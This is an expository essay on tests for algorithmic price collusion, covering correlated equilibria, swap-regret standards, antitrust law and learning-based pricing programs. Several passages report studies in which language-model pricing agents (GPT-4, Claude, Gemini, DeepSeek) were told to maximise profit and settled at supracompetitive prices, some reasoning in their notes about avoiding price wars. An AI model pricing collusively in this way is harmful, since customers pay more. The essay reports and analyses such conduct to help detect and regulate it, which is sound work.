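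A price cut can be unprofitable even without punishment, because there is little to gain from undercutting near the Nash price. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, the share of unprofitable cuts was even higher, at 41%. Frick therefore also examined the price paths after the cuts at the end of training, and found punishment and recovery in all the simulations he counted as successful.

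In the other cases the gains were tiny. Across all the cuts at the end of training, the median gain was 0.003% and three quarters were below 0.017%. These figures spread the gain from one period over 100 periods. Suppose both firms charge 1.56, which gives an index of 0.3. Even if the rival never reacts, a firm that cuts to its best reply earns about 0.9% more in that period, or 0.009% when spread over 100 periods. Gains this small are therefore weak evidence about whether the rival punished. The incentive to undercut was weak mainly because prices weren't very high, and a frequency test would reject such records only narrowly.

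Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another learning method, which reached an index above 0.8 in about 5,000 periods. But it did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did, so the highest prices in the study came from programs that any competitor could have undercut without retaliation.

### Markets of language models

Language models don't have to learn a pricing strategy from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in the logit duopoly and told them in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula, and they carried short written plans from one period to the next. The researchers tested two prompts, each in 21 markets for 300 periods, and both led to prices above the Nash level. Profits were close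 to monopoly profit with the prompt that stressed long-run profit, and lower with the prompt that mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. The main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues tested whether the possibility of retaliation affected the agents' prices by resetting some markets to an earlier point and replacing an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that reasoning about avoiding a price war keeps prices up, though the rival might not start one. To study how rivals respond, they use a regression, which shows that agents charged less after a competitor had charged less. They call this consistent with reward and punishment, but firms that choose their best one-period reply would also behave this way, so only the size and duration of the response could distinguish the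 two.

The results vary widely between models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found prices above the Nash level in 76% of markets with the first prompt and 29% with the second. The average price with the second prompt was below the Nash level, and markets with prices below that level also fail the frequency test.

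Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, then studied markets with four firms, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. Each combination of models ran in 20 markets for 200 periods. The Nash price in these markets is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. When all four firms used the same model, the outcomes were as follows.

| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Markets near monopoly profit |
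|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 of 20 |

The GPT markets had the lowest index and the highest prices. In most of them, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

Undercutting would have paid well in the profitable markets. Each firm earns 0.20 at the monopoly price, and a firm that alone cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34. There was also little visible retaliation to deter undercutting. During the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini firms lowered their prices after about half of all new undercuts. Later, across all their markets, Claude firms did so 18% of the time and Gemini firms 22%. This suggests that the agents mostly stopped looking for better prices once the market had settled. However, Lee didn't force any deviations, and a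 deep cut might have provoked a stronger reaction. The undercuts that occurred naturally seem often to have been tiny or brief. About half the time, the undercut firm's price was within two cents of its rival's in the next period, although the undercut firm had seldom lowered its own price.

Four of the Gemini markets are easier to interpret. All the firms opened at 3.00 and stayed there, and each earned about 0.034. A single firm could have raised its profit to about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.79. All the firms in a market would also have earned more if they had moved together to the monopoly price. A threat of punishment could in principle hold prices at 3.00, but the firms would have no reason to want that price. The agents nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

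### What frequencies can separate

An analyst who knows the payoffs can tell from price frequencies that the firms in those four markets charged more than a monopolist would. Such prices point to failed optimisation, because colluding firms would earn more at lower prices. Frequencies also show when a record fails the test because prices were too low, as in many of Garra's markets. Prices that low may indicate a price war or a badly designed program, but not successful collusion.

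The analyst can sometimes conclude more by assuming how patient the firms are. If both firms always charge High in the discount game and $\delta$ is below 1/3, no punishment can explain it. The same reasoning works in any game where a firm gains more from undercutting than its rivals could take away later. With realistic values of $\delta$, this reasoning will seldom rule out punishment as an explanation.

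When prices lie between the Nash and monopoly levels, as they do in most contested cases, price frequencies don't show why a firm doesn't undercut its rivals. The Q-learning programs of 2020 and Frick's proximal policy programs both reached an index above 0.8, but only the Q-learning programs used punishments. To find out whether the threat of punishment is the reason, someone has to make a firm charge a different price and watch how its rivals respond, or query the rivals' programs directly.

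A single one-period price cut isn't enough for this, since a program may punish the obvious deviation and ignore a more profitable one. The investigator should also try other prices and longer cuts. She should compare the rivals' response with their best one-period reply, so as not to mistake ordinary competition for punishment. If no cut raises the firm's profit once the rivals have reacted, the high price is a best response in the repeated game. If some cut is profitable, the firm has been missing a gain, even if its rivals punish some other cuts.

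## What it means when they pass

If each firm in the discount game charged High in two thirds of all periods, the record only just passes the test. The only correlated equilibrium that fits it picks High-High, High-Low and Low-High with equal probability. Economists disagree about whether a regulator should worry.

No Nash equilibrium produces these frequencies, and Chambers and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch may reveal collusion or communication before play. Firms that choose independently and well end up in a Nash equilibrium. If their prices are correlated, something must have caused the correlation, possibly a secret agreement or private information.

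Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, would clear both firms of collusion because neither has any swap regret in the three-way draw. They use swap regret to measure whether a seller approximately best responds to its market, and they hold that a seller who does is not colluding. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, would also use low swap regret to stop pricing programs from colluding.

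The two views conflict only where correlated equilibrium allows outcomes that Nash equilibrium does not. In the three-price game, a record passes only if both firms always charge the Nash price, which nobody finds suspicious.

### Averages of Nash equilibria

Innocent firms can easily fail a test that compares their price frequencies with a single Nash equilibrium. Suppose firm 2 discounts for 300 days while firm 1 charges High. Then firm 2's warehouse floods, and firm 1 starts discounting. When firm 2 reopens, its best reply is to charge High, and the firms stay that way for 700 days. Each firm always charged its best reply to the other's price, and they never communicated. But firm 1 charged High 30% of the time and firm 2 70%, and no single Nash equilibrium has those frequencies.

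The remedy is to compare the record with every weighted average of Nash equilibria. In the discount game, the firms' High frequencies in the three Nash equilibria are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Each pair sums to 1, so every average does too. Frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7 match one of these averages and are not suspicious, but frequencies of two thirds each are still suspicious because they sum to 4/3.

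The sum has a simple meaning. If $x$ and $y$ are the High frequencies of firms 1 and 2, then

$$x+y-1=q_{HH}-q_{LL}.$$

The price frequencies therefore show how much more often both firms charged High than both charged Low. If these two outcomes are equally common in a correlated equilibrium, with frequency $h$ each, then each of the two outcomes with different prices must occur at least that often. Such an equilibrium is an average of Nash equilibria, with weight $4h$ on the one in which each firm chooses its price by a fair coin toss and the rest on the two in which one firm always charges Low and the other High. So if the firms are in a correlated equilibrium of this game, the sum shows whether it is an average of Nash equilibria.

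In other games, a correlated equilibrium that is not an average of Nash equilibria can have the same frequencies as a Nash equilibrium. *Decentralized Knowledge and Learning in Strategic Multi-user Communication* (2008), a paper on communication networks, notes that the correlated equilibria of a finite game include all averages of its Nash equilibria and may include others. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) uses a game of Chicken in which a player who yields to an aggressive opponent gets 3 and the opponent gets 10. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player yields 60% of the time and averages 6. These figures imply that each gets 8 if both yield and nothing if neither does. Now suppose a mediator has both yield 20% of the time and only one yield the other 80%, split equally between the two. Neither gains by disobeying. Each player still yields 60% of the time, so the frequencies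 do not distinguish this arrangement from the mixed Nash equilibrium, but each now averages 6.8. No average of Nash equilibria pays both players that much.

Even in the discount game, a sum other than 1 doesn't mean that the firms have gained. If each charges High a third of the time, the sum is 2/3, and the only correlated equilibrium with those frequencies pays each firm 14/3, less than the 5 it would get if the firms set their prices by tossing separate coins. A cartel would be unlikely to choose correlation that lowers its members' profits. If the firms charge High 60% and 50% of the time, the sum is 1.1, and their average profit in a correlated equilibrium is between 5.25 and 5.55, at most slightly more than they would get by taking turns. A sum above 1 is therefore more suspicious than a sum below 1, but a small excess is weak evidence of a profitable conspiracy.

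A cartel can also keep the sum at exactly 1. Firms that agree to take turns discounting produce the same average of two Nash equilibria as firms that fall into the pattern by accident. Real cartels do share out business in this way. In August 2026 a federal jury in Oklahoma City convicted an erosion-control company and two individuals of rigging bids for public construction work. According to Morrison Foerster, the evidence showed that the defendants and their competitors had divided contracts by region, then bid deliberately high or not at all. Those bidders may well have passed up profitable bids, but in the discount game the firm whose turn it is to charge High gains nothing by cheating, so neither the frequencies nor the firms' regret would reveal the agreement.

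### Correlation without an agreement

A regulator can learn something about the firms' information from a sum other than 1. If both firms watched the same public signal, such as the weather, each would know what the other had seen. They would play one Nash equilibrium when it rained and another when it was dry, and the sum would be 1. For each firm to reach two thirds, a firm charging High must be unsure whether its rival is charging High or Low, so the firms need signals that are private but related.

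A middleman could send such signals, but they can also arise innocently. Hartline, Long and Zhang argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices, since firms in the same market learn about the same customers. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, so they can all charge more on a Tuesday without colluding. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* makes the point more generally. Every correlated equilibrium is what independent firms would do if each had the right private information, so a rule that allows only Nash equilibria of the original game forbids firms from using what they know.

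The hotel example doesn't quite settle the question for the discount game, because the day of the week is public and changes what each price earns, whereas the discount game's payoffs never change. Learning programs are a better example, because they can generate correlation themselves. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) study whether two programs, each seeing only what its own actions would have earned, can reach a correlated equilibrium in which the correlation has no value. This means that each player could do equally well with one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium has this property.

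They prove that the programs often can't reach such an equilibrium. For any program without swap regret and any of a broad class of opponents that shift gradually away from slightly worse actions, there are games in which their joint play always stays a fixed distance from every such equilibrium, and therefore from every Nash equilibrium. An authority that treated distance from Nash equilibrium as a sign of communication would sometimes accuse programs that had never exchanged a message.

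This is strong evidence against the comparison with single Nash equilibria, but it doesn't refute the comparison with averages of them. When firms in the discount game take turns, each earns 5.5, while the best fixed price would earn 5, so a firm gains 0.5 per period from knowing whose turn it is. In the three-way draw, a firm that always charged Low would earn $(7+7+3)/3=17/3$, the same as it gets by following the mediator. In this sense, a firm gains nothing from the correlation that makes frequencies of two thirds each look suspicious, although it does gain from the correlation in an innocent average. The theorem shows that programs may have to create correlation of the kind firms gain from. It doesn't show whether they also end up outside the averages of Nash equilibria, and its games are constructed to defeat the programs rather than taken from real markets.

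However, learning programs can also produce these averages without a middleman. Foster and Vohra showed that for almost any correlated equilibrium, some calibrated way of learning leads to it, so the three-way draw is a possible outcome of learning. Nobody has shown how often ordinary pricing programs would arrive there. Averages of two thirds each are a reason to look for a shared data supplier or a common adviser, but if the search found none, they would be weak evidence of collusion.

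### Low regret as the standard

Hartline, Long and Zhang want a definition of non-collusion that a seller can satisfy whatever its competitors do. The definition should also let sellers use information and never count optimising as collusion. Low swap regret meets these conditions, and known algorithms achieve it in any market.

They chose swap regret over external regret because of an example with two sellers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each customer's values for the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55, but seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.178 per customer, while the best single price would earn 0.177, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever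 it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret. External regret doesn't detect this because the profit seller 1 gains by recognising low-value customers offsets what it loses by not competing for the others.

Chassang and Ortner propose to enforce the standard with a "wrapper", a second program around the firm's own. The inner program recommends a price, and the wrapper normally charges it. If, judging from the records, another price would have earned more in the same circumstances, the wrapper charges that instead. This guarantees that the firm has no swap regret in the long run, and the regulator never needs to understand the inner program. Chassang and Ortner acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the short run, and that firms sometimes have good reasons to give up profit today, for example to gain experience by selling more.

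If every firm used a wrapper, joint prices would approach a correlated equilibrium. This would rule out schemes that rely on future rewards and punishments and, in many markets, high prices altogether. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* proves that two programs without swap regret in a symmetric logit duopoly end up within two price steps of the Nash price almost all the time, so low regret is an excellent standard for a market like that.

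The regret standard is less effective in the discount game. Suppose both firms subscribe to a pricing service that recommends the three-way draw. Each follows the recommendations because it can't gain by deviating, so neither has any regret, and together they earn more than in any average of Nash equilibria. The service has raised their profits by coordinating their prices, yet the regret standard clears both the firms and the service. Chambers and colleagues' comparison could detect this sort of arrangement.

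Chassang and Ortner's definition of competition is stricter than their remedy. They call an industry competitive if, at every point in the history of play, every firm's price maximises its current profit given how its rivals behave. They note that the firms must then play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every period. When payoffs are fixed and known, as in the discount game, competitive firms could therefore produce only averages of Nash equilibria. Two thirds each would not be competitive on this definition, although firms with wrappers could reach that outcome.

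### High prices without threats

When only one firm meets the regret standard, prices can stay high without threats, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found for identical goods. This can also happen in the three-price game. Suppose that, whatever firm 1 does, firm 2 draws its price at random each period, charging the midpoint with probability 85% and the monopoly price with probability 15%. Firm 1 uses a program without swap regret, which learns the best reply to these prices. Firm 1 would earn 0.3198 on average at the midpoint, 0.3185 at the Nash price and 0.2374 at the monopoly price, so it settles at the midpoint.

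Firm 1 then earns about 0.320 and firm 2 about 0.291, compared with 0.223 each in the Nash equilibrium. Their collusion indices are 0.85 and 0.60. Firm 1 has no regret, but firm 2 does, because it would have earned 0.310 by always charging the Nash price with firm 1's price held at the midpoint.

Neither firm can gain much by replacing its program. Firm 1 can't improve on the best reply to a fixed lottery. Firm 2 can earn slightly more by charging the monopoly price a little over 12% of the time, just enough to keep firm 1 at the midpoint. After that, no other program would earn it more in the long run, because no one can earn more than the best fixed lottery does against a rival without swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every repeated game has an approximate equilibrium of this kind. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to be wider, because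 both firms are optimising and neither program contains a threat.

Hartline disagrees in a short reply published in February 2026, *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*. He argues that firm 2 is behaving non-competitively, firm 1 is behaving competitively, and nobody is colluding. Collusion needs at least two willing parties, so a firm must always have some reasonable way of not colluding. A firm facing unchanging demand can do nothing more reasonable than learn its best price, so if firm 1 counted as colluding, no conduct would be safe. Hartline also rejects the claim that firm 2 is behaving reasonably. In his view, competitive prices are those of the stage game, and exploiting how a rival will learn is exactly the conduct that regulation should curb.

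He seems right about firm 1. To bring prices down, it would have to charge less than its most profitable price in a market where its rival isn't reacting to it, and it is hard to see what rule could require that.

Firm 2's behavior is harder to classify. If it always charged the Nash price, firm 1 would learn to do the same, and firm 2's profit would fall from 0.291 to 0.223. Nobody wrote a threat into firm 1's program, but firm 2 loses by undercutting, as it would if firm 1 meant to retaliate. This comes close to collusion in Harrington's sense if ordinary learning counts as retaliation, but not if retaliation has to be a policy that a firm would otherwise have no reason to follow. The second view is more natural, since firm 1 would respond the same way to any fall in demand at higher prices.

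Firm 2 can keep prices high without intending to. Suppose two firms with zero costs sell identical goods to a customer who will pay up to 1, and firm 2 picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Firm 1 learns to charge one half and earns 1/4 per period on average. Firm 2 earns 1/8, so the customer pays 3/8 on average, although the competitive price is zero. A regulator who looked only at firm 2's prices could not tell whether it was manipulating its rival or pricing without any strategy.

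Hartline accepts this and concludes that regulators must act against both sorts of seller. A rule against collusion would then also prohibit pricing badly. Aaron Roth, one of the five researchers behind the original result, told Quanta Magazine that being "kind of dumb" hasn't historically been illegal. Chassang and Ortner are more cautious and don't count every failure to optimise as collusion.

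### The legal requirement of an agreement

In the United States, the legal test is whether the firms agreed, which matches neither view of a pass. Courts have not always required proof that the firms communicated. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the big tobacco companies without evidence of an express agreement. The three largest had charged almost identical prices from 1928 to 1940. According to Chassang and Ortner, courts have since become more demanding. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone does not. A record that passes the frequency test would not help a plaintiff much, because it is consistent with each firm having followed its own interest.

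The situation is different when competitors use the same pricing service. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit against hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found it sufficient to allege that the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy data to the same platform, knew their competitors were doing so, and then followed the platform's recommendations at a very high rate. Those points did not include whether any hotel could have gained by ignoring a recommendation. The ruling concerned only whether the case could proceed. Daniel Glad, who oversees criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, pointed out in September 2026 that in a criminal case the government must still prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

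Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between people don't apply to algorithms, and that existing antitrust law can cover tacit collusion between algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang, by contrast, criticise recent laws in California and New York for trying to suppress implicit communication between programs, since programs that learn well may be unable to avoid it.

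European Union law is somewhat broader, since firms can engage in a concerted practice without settling on a plan. But the Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel conduct proves concertation only if nothing else plausibly explains it. Firms whose prices fit a correlated equilibrium could argue that each was charging its most profitable price given what it knew.

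## What is lost when prices are not recorded together

Firms can honestly make that argument only if their prices coincided in the way a correlated equilibrium requires, and price frequencies don't show how prices coincided. Suppose each firm in the discount game charged High in exactly half of all periods, and both did so together in a share $h$ of them. Low-Low then also has share $h$, and each mixed outcome has share $\tfrac12-h$. Each firm's average profit is

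$$6h+3h+(4+7)\big(\tfrac12-h\big)=5.5-2h .$$

The correlation between the two firms' prices is $4h-1$. It runs from −1, when the prices always differ, to 1, when they always match.

| Share of High-High | Profit per firm | Correlation | Swap regret per firm | Correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (taking turns) | 5.5 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1/8 | 5.25 | −0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 1/4 (independent) | 5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
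| 3/8 | 4.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 1/2 (always matching) | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | No |

The frequency test accepts every row, because the price frequencies are the same throughout and at least one of these records is a correlated equilibrium. Its mistakes are not very alarming for a regulator looking for profitable schemes, since the firms in the last two rows earn less than they would if they set prices by tossing coins. The mistakes may matter more to customers, because one shop always has a discount when the firms take turns, but half the time neither shop has one when they match.

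### Bounds on profit and regret

Price frequencies still limit how often each pair of prices can have occurred. If firm 1 charged High on 600 of 1,000 days and firm 2 on 500, they both charged High on at least 100 days and at most 500. If $h$ is again the share of days on which both charged High, firm 1 averaged $5.6-2h$ and firm 2 averaged $5.9-2h$. Firm 1's average profit was therefore between 4.6 and 5.4, and firm 2's between 4.9 and 5.7. The record is a correlated equilibrium only if $h$ is at most 0.25.

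In this game, one extra number is enough to determine $h$. An auditor who learns from firm 1's accounts that it averaged 5.0 can work out that $h=0.3$. With three prices per firm, four numbers are missing, and with ten prices, 81 are.

In larger games, an analyst can find the bounds by linear programming. She keeps the frequency equations from the test, drops the incentive inequalities, and finds the joint frequencies that maximize and minimize a firm's profit $\sum_a q(a)u_i(a)$. With two firms this is a transport problem, like shipping goods from warehouses with given stocks to shops with given orders. Doval and Eilat (2023), in *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, point out the same connection to transport problems in a closely related setting, where an analyst knows how often a person took each action and how often each state of the world occurred, but not which actions were taken in which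 states. Some joint distribution always fits such records, since actions and states could be independent, but there may be none that also makes the person's choices sensible.

How wide the bounds are depends on the payoffs. If each firm uses two prices, H and L, the joint record affects a firm's profit only through

$$q_{HH}\,\big[u(H,H)+u(L,L)-u(H,L)-u(L,H)\big].$$

In the discount game the bracket is −2, which is why matching lowers profit. For the midpoint and Nash prices of the three-price game it is only 0.03, so the missing record makes little difference to profit. Two firms that each split their time equally between those prices earned between 0.248 and 0.263 each. Each would have earned more, 0.266, by always charging the Nash price, so the missing record doesn't change the verdict either. In the linear duopoly, where firms can use any number of prices, the only missing quantity is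 the covariance between the two firms' margins.

With two firms, the analyst can also calculate exactly what any constant price would have earned, because that depends only on how often the rival charged each of its prices:

$$R_i^{\text{ext}}=\max_k\sum_{a_j}m_j(a_j)\,u_i(k,a_j)\;-\;\sum_a q(a)u_i(a).$$

Only the second term is uncertain, so bounds on profit give bounds on external regret. In the 1,000-day example, firm 1 would have averaged 5 at either fixed price. Its external regret is therefore between −0.4 and 0.4, and a negative value means that it earned more than it would have at any fixed price.

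Swap regret is harder to bound from above than from below. One linear program finds the smallest total swap regret that fits the records, which is the outside observer's guaranteed profit. To find the largest, the simplest method solves a separate linear program for every rule that either keeps or replaces each of a firm's prices. A firm with three prices has 27 such rules, and a firm with ten has ten billion.

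Even when price frequencies prove that at least one firm missed a gain, they may not show which. Doval and Eilat's theorem can be applied to one firm at a time by treating its rival's price as the state of the world. In the discount game, this identifies at least one firm that missed a gain in every record that fails the test, because firm 1's conditions define two sides of the diamond of compatible frequencies and firm 2's define the other two.

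In other games, each player could have no regret under some joint record, but no single record clears both. One example is the three-by-three game that Nau and McCardle borrowed from Bernheim. Suppose row splits its time between Top and Bottom, and column splits its time between Left and Right. Row has no regret if the players always met at Top-Right and Bottom-Left, where row earns 7 and column earns nothing. Column has no regret if they always met at the other two corners. The frequencies imply that the players' combined regret is at least 3 per period, but all of it could belong to either player.

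### Three or more firms

With more than two firms, the analyst may not even know what a constant price would have earned. Suppose three firms with no costs sell identical goods to a customer who buys one unit from the cheapest. Two of them each charge a dollar half the time and 20 cents the other half. If the third always charged 99 cents, it would sell only when both rivals were at a dollar. It would earn 49.5 cents on average if the rivals' prices moved together, about 25 cents if they were independent, and nothing if the rivals took turns charging a dollar. In the last case, its best constant price would be 19 cents.

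The linear program must then treat both terms of the regret formula as unknown. For identical goods, though, the analyst does not need a full joint record, because only the lowest rival price matters to a firm that deviates, a fact that Maiti and colleagues use. For external regret, it would be enough to know each firm's average profit and how often its rivals' lowest price was at each level.

### The same prices, drawn together or apart

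The best coarse correlated equilibrium for two identical firms shows how much can depend on whether prices are recorded together. In it, both firms always charge the same randomly drawn price, which is at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$. Each earns $1/e\approx 0.37$, exactly what it could earn by charging a fixed price below most of the draws.

Now let each firm draw its own price from the same distribution. Each firm's price frequencies are unchanged, and so is the 0.37 that a fixed price would earn. But a firm that charges $p<1$ now makes the sale with probability $1/(ep)$, and two firms at a price of 1 share it, so each earns

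$$\int_{1/e}^{1}p\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p^2}\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p}\,dp+\frac{1}{2e^2}=\frac1e-\frac{1}{2e^2}\approx 0.30 .$$

Each firm now has an external regret of about 0.07, and the record is no longer a coarse correlated equilibrium. Customers pay 0.60 on average instead of 0.74. If one firm's price were high whenever the other's was low, customers would pay 0.51.

External regret and swap regret rank the two records in opposite order. Matching firms have no external regret but a swap regret of about 0.37. Firms that draw prices independently have a swap regret of only 0.07, all of it from periods in which they charged 1 and could at best share the sale. The frequency test rejects both records because the prices are far above cost. A test for coarse correlated equilibrium that used only frequencies would accept both.

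Matching is the firms' best arrangement here because it raises profit without making any fixed price more attractive. The same is true for bidders in an auction, who gain when the winning bid is low. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, prove that in a coarse equilibrium of a first-price auction the seller gets at least $1-2/e$, or about 26%, of the second-highest bidder's value. Two bidders who always make the same bid, drawn from the mirror image of this price distribution, reduce revenue to that minimum. Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, finds that identical bids also produce the seller's worst case when the item is worth the same to every bidder but bidders may have different information about its value.

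Price frequencies can fail to reveal a scheme, whether or not it is profitable. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that coordination can be profitable while each firm's own price distribution stays competitive.

### Testing joint records directly

As Chambers and colleagues note, an auditor who has joint records and knows the payoffs can test for correlated equilibrium directly, by putting the observed joint frequencies into the incentive inequalities. This is easy even for ten firms with ten prices each, because 1,000 days of records contain at most 1,000 of the ten billion possible price combinations.

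Recording prices together also shows which firm missed gains and at which price. Suppose that in the 1,000-day example both firms charged High on 300 days. On the 500 days when firm 2 charged High, firm 1 charged High on 300 and Low on 200. Firm 2 could have gained 100 by charging Low on all 500 days instead. Firm 1 could not have gained by replacing either of its prices. From each firm's price frequencies alone, an auditor could say only that the firms' combined missed gains were between 0 and 1,600.

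### Screens for dependence

Even without a full equilibrium test, an investigator can use joint records to check whether firms' prices depend on each other in ways that costs and demand don't explain. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) develops two such checks for procurement auctions, in which the lowest bidder wins the contract. The model assumes that each firm's private information about its own costs is unrelated to its rivals' private information. Competing firms' bids should then be independent after accounting for all publicly known cost information. Bids should also be *exchangeable*, meaning that a firm responds to its rivals' costs and not to their identities.

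They applied the checks to highway maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. They divided each bid by the engineer's estimate of the job's cost, then used a regression to remove the effects of the firm's distance from the site, its spare capacity, its experience in the state, and its rivals' distance and capacity. The regression also allowed for differences between contracts. The unexplained part of each firm's bids should have been unrelated to the unexplained part of its rivals' bids.

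Of the 23 pairs of firms that had bid against each other often enough to test, four failed the independence check at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one failure. Three of the pairs had bid against each other only a few times a year and worked in different submarkets. The fourth pair had bid against each other on 67 contracts, and the correlation between the unexplained parts of their bids was −0.52, more than four standard errors from zero. One of the two was the largest firm in the market, whose owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s. That firm and another competitor also failed the exchangeability check.

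Phantom bidding, in which one cartel member bids to win while another bids high for show, should produce a negative correlation. The firms that take turns in the discount game show the same pattern in extreme form, but their record is a correlated equilibrium with no regret. A screen for dependence would therefore flag them even though they would pass an equilibrium test.

Conversely, dependence screens can miss a uniform rise in prices, which is what price frequencies reveal best when costs are known. Bajari and Ye point out that if every firm in a market worked out its competitive bid and then added 10%, the bids would pass all their conditions. However, they knew of no real cartel that had disguised its bids well enough to pass both checks.

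Another screen compares losing bids with the winning one. *Missing Bids* documents Japanese procurement auctions in which very few losing bids were just above the winning bid. This is suspicious because a winner with no close competitor could have bid higher with little risk of losing. Separate bid histories for each firm can't reveal this pattern because they don't show how far apart the firms' bids were in any particular auction.

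### Innocent reasons for dependence

Two shops' prices can move together just because both shops respond to the same demand. Suppose half of all days are busy and half are quiet, and each shop independently charges High with probability 80% on busy days and 20% on quiet days. Each charges High half the time overall, and both charge High on $(0.64+0.04)/2=34\%$ of days, compared with 25% if their prices were unrelated. The correlation is 0.36, but it disappears when an investigator looks at busy and quiet days separately.

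She can correct only for things she knows about. Bajari and Ye at first left experience in the state out of their regression and found many failures of independence and exchangeability. When they described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately suggested that the regression was missing familiarity with state regulations. A shared supplier can have a similar effect. If two firms always base their bids on the same subcontractor's quote and a third does not, the first two firms' bids will be positively correlated. The contractors could not think of an omitted cost that would explain the suspicious pairs, but Bajari and Ye still treated those pairs only as candidates for investigation.

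Shared software can make sellers' prices dependent. Two copies of a deterministic program set the same price whenever they receive the same data. The supplier may have designed the program to coordinate its customers, or two shops may have bought the same popular product and given it the same public information. The joint record of prices would look the same in both cases.

### Correlated experiments

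Programs' prices can move together even when the programs don't share data or observe each other's prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied a standard learning method called upper confidence bound (UCB). For each price, the program takes the average profit so far and adds a bonus that is larger the less often it has tried that price. It then charges the price with the highest total, using chance only to break ties.

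The Nash and midpoint prices of the three-price game illustrate what happens when profits contain no random noise. Each program begins by trying both prices once. If they try them in the same order, both record a profit of 0.304 for the midpoint and 0.223 for the Nash price. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0.185 for the midpoint and 0.310 for the Nash price. Either way, the two programs then have identical data, so they charge the same price as each other in every later period. The midpoint's average profit therefore approaches 0.304 and the Nash price's approaches 0.223, and the programs settle on the midpoint. Hansen and colleagues prove that this happens in every game of this type, with the lower price's share of periods falling to zero.

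Random noise in profits breaks the pattern by giving the programs different data. Hansen and colleagues simulated two sellers with linear demand and 91 possible prices, where the Nash price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. With the noisiest profits, the median price after two million periods was 0.47, and the sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of 500 runs. With the least noise, the median was 0.75, and the prices were that close in 69% of runs. When the sellers used a method that tried a random price 1% of the time, prices stayed close to the Nash level however little noise there was.

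Like Wu and Zeevi's sellers, the programs mistakenly attribute the effect of both prices to their own price alone. In an online appendix to the study, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) calculate the size of this error when past prices matched perfectly. In the simulated market, a seller would estimate that raising its price by one unit reduces its sales by 0.3 units, when the true figure is 0.9.

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) extended the analysis to other learning methods in the prisoner's dilemma. They found that the outcome depends on *synchronicity*, or how often the rival makes the same choice when a program chooses a given action. If the two programs' choices have no positive correlation, both always estimate that the low price earns more. If each program has used the Nash price half the time and the midpoint price half the time, the midpoint appears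 more profitable only if their prices matched in more than about 61% of periods. An auditor who has only price frequencies would see the same even split whether or not the programs had passed that threshold.

In their model, two identical programs with no randomness always end up at the high price. Programs that keep experimenting at a constant random rate never do in the long run. Programs whose experiments die out may or may not, depending on how often their early trials coincided. Courts sometimes treat conduct that would make no sense without an agreement as evidence of one, but none of these programs contains any model of a competitor. Hansen and colleagues add that firms may jointly benefit from choosing software that does not account for competitors, which is a reason for caution about intent.

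It is unclear how common this is in real markets. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) observe in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that research on algorithmic collusion has focused on a few algorithms, mostly Q-learning, and that there is no evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning. Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of correlated experiments in Amazon prices that other researchers had collected every 25 minutes in 2014 and 2015. Online prices are public, so anyone can record them together.

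Across 830 products, the correlation between the top two sellers' prices tended to be close to either 0 or 1. Hansen and colleagues had no sales data, so they used variation in the number of new reviews as a stand-in for noise in demand. For products where that number varied least, the top two sellers' prices were more strongly correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the simulations, but Hansen and colleagues don't claim that correlated experiments caused this pattern, since they could not observe the sellers' costs or algorithms.

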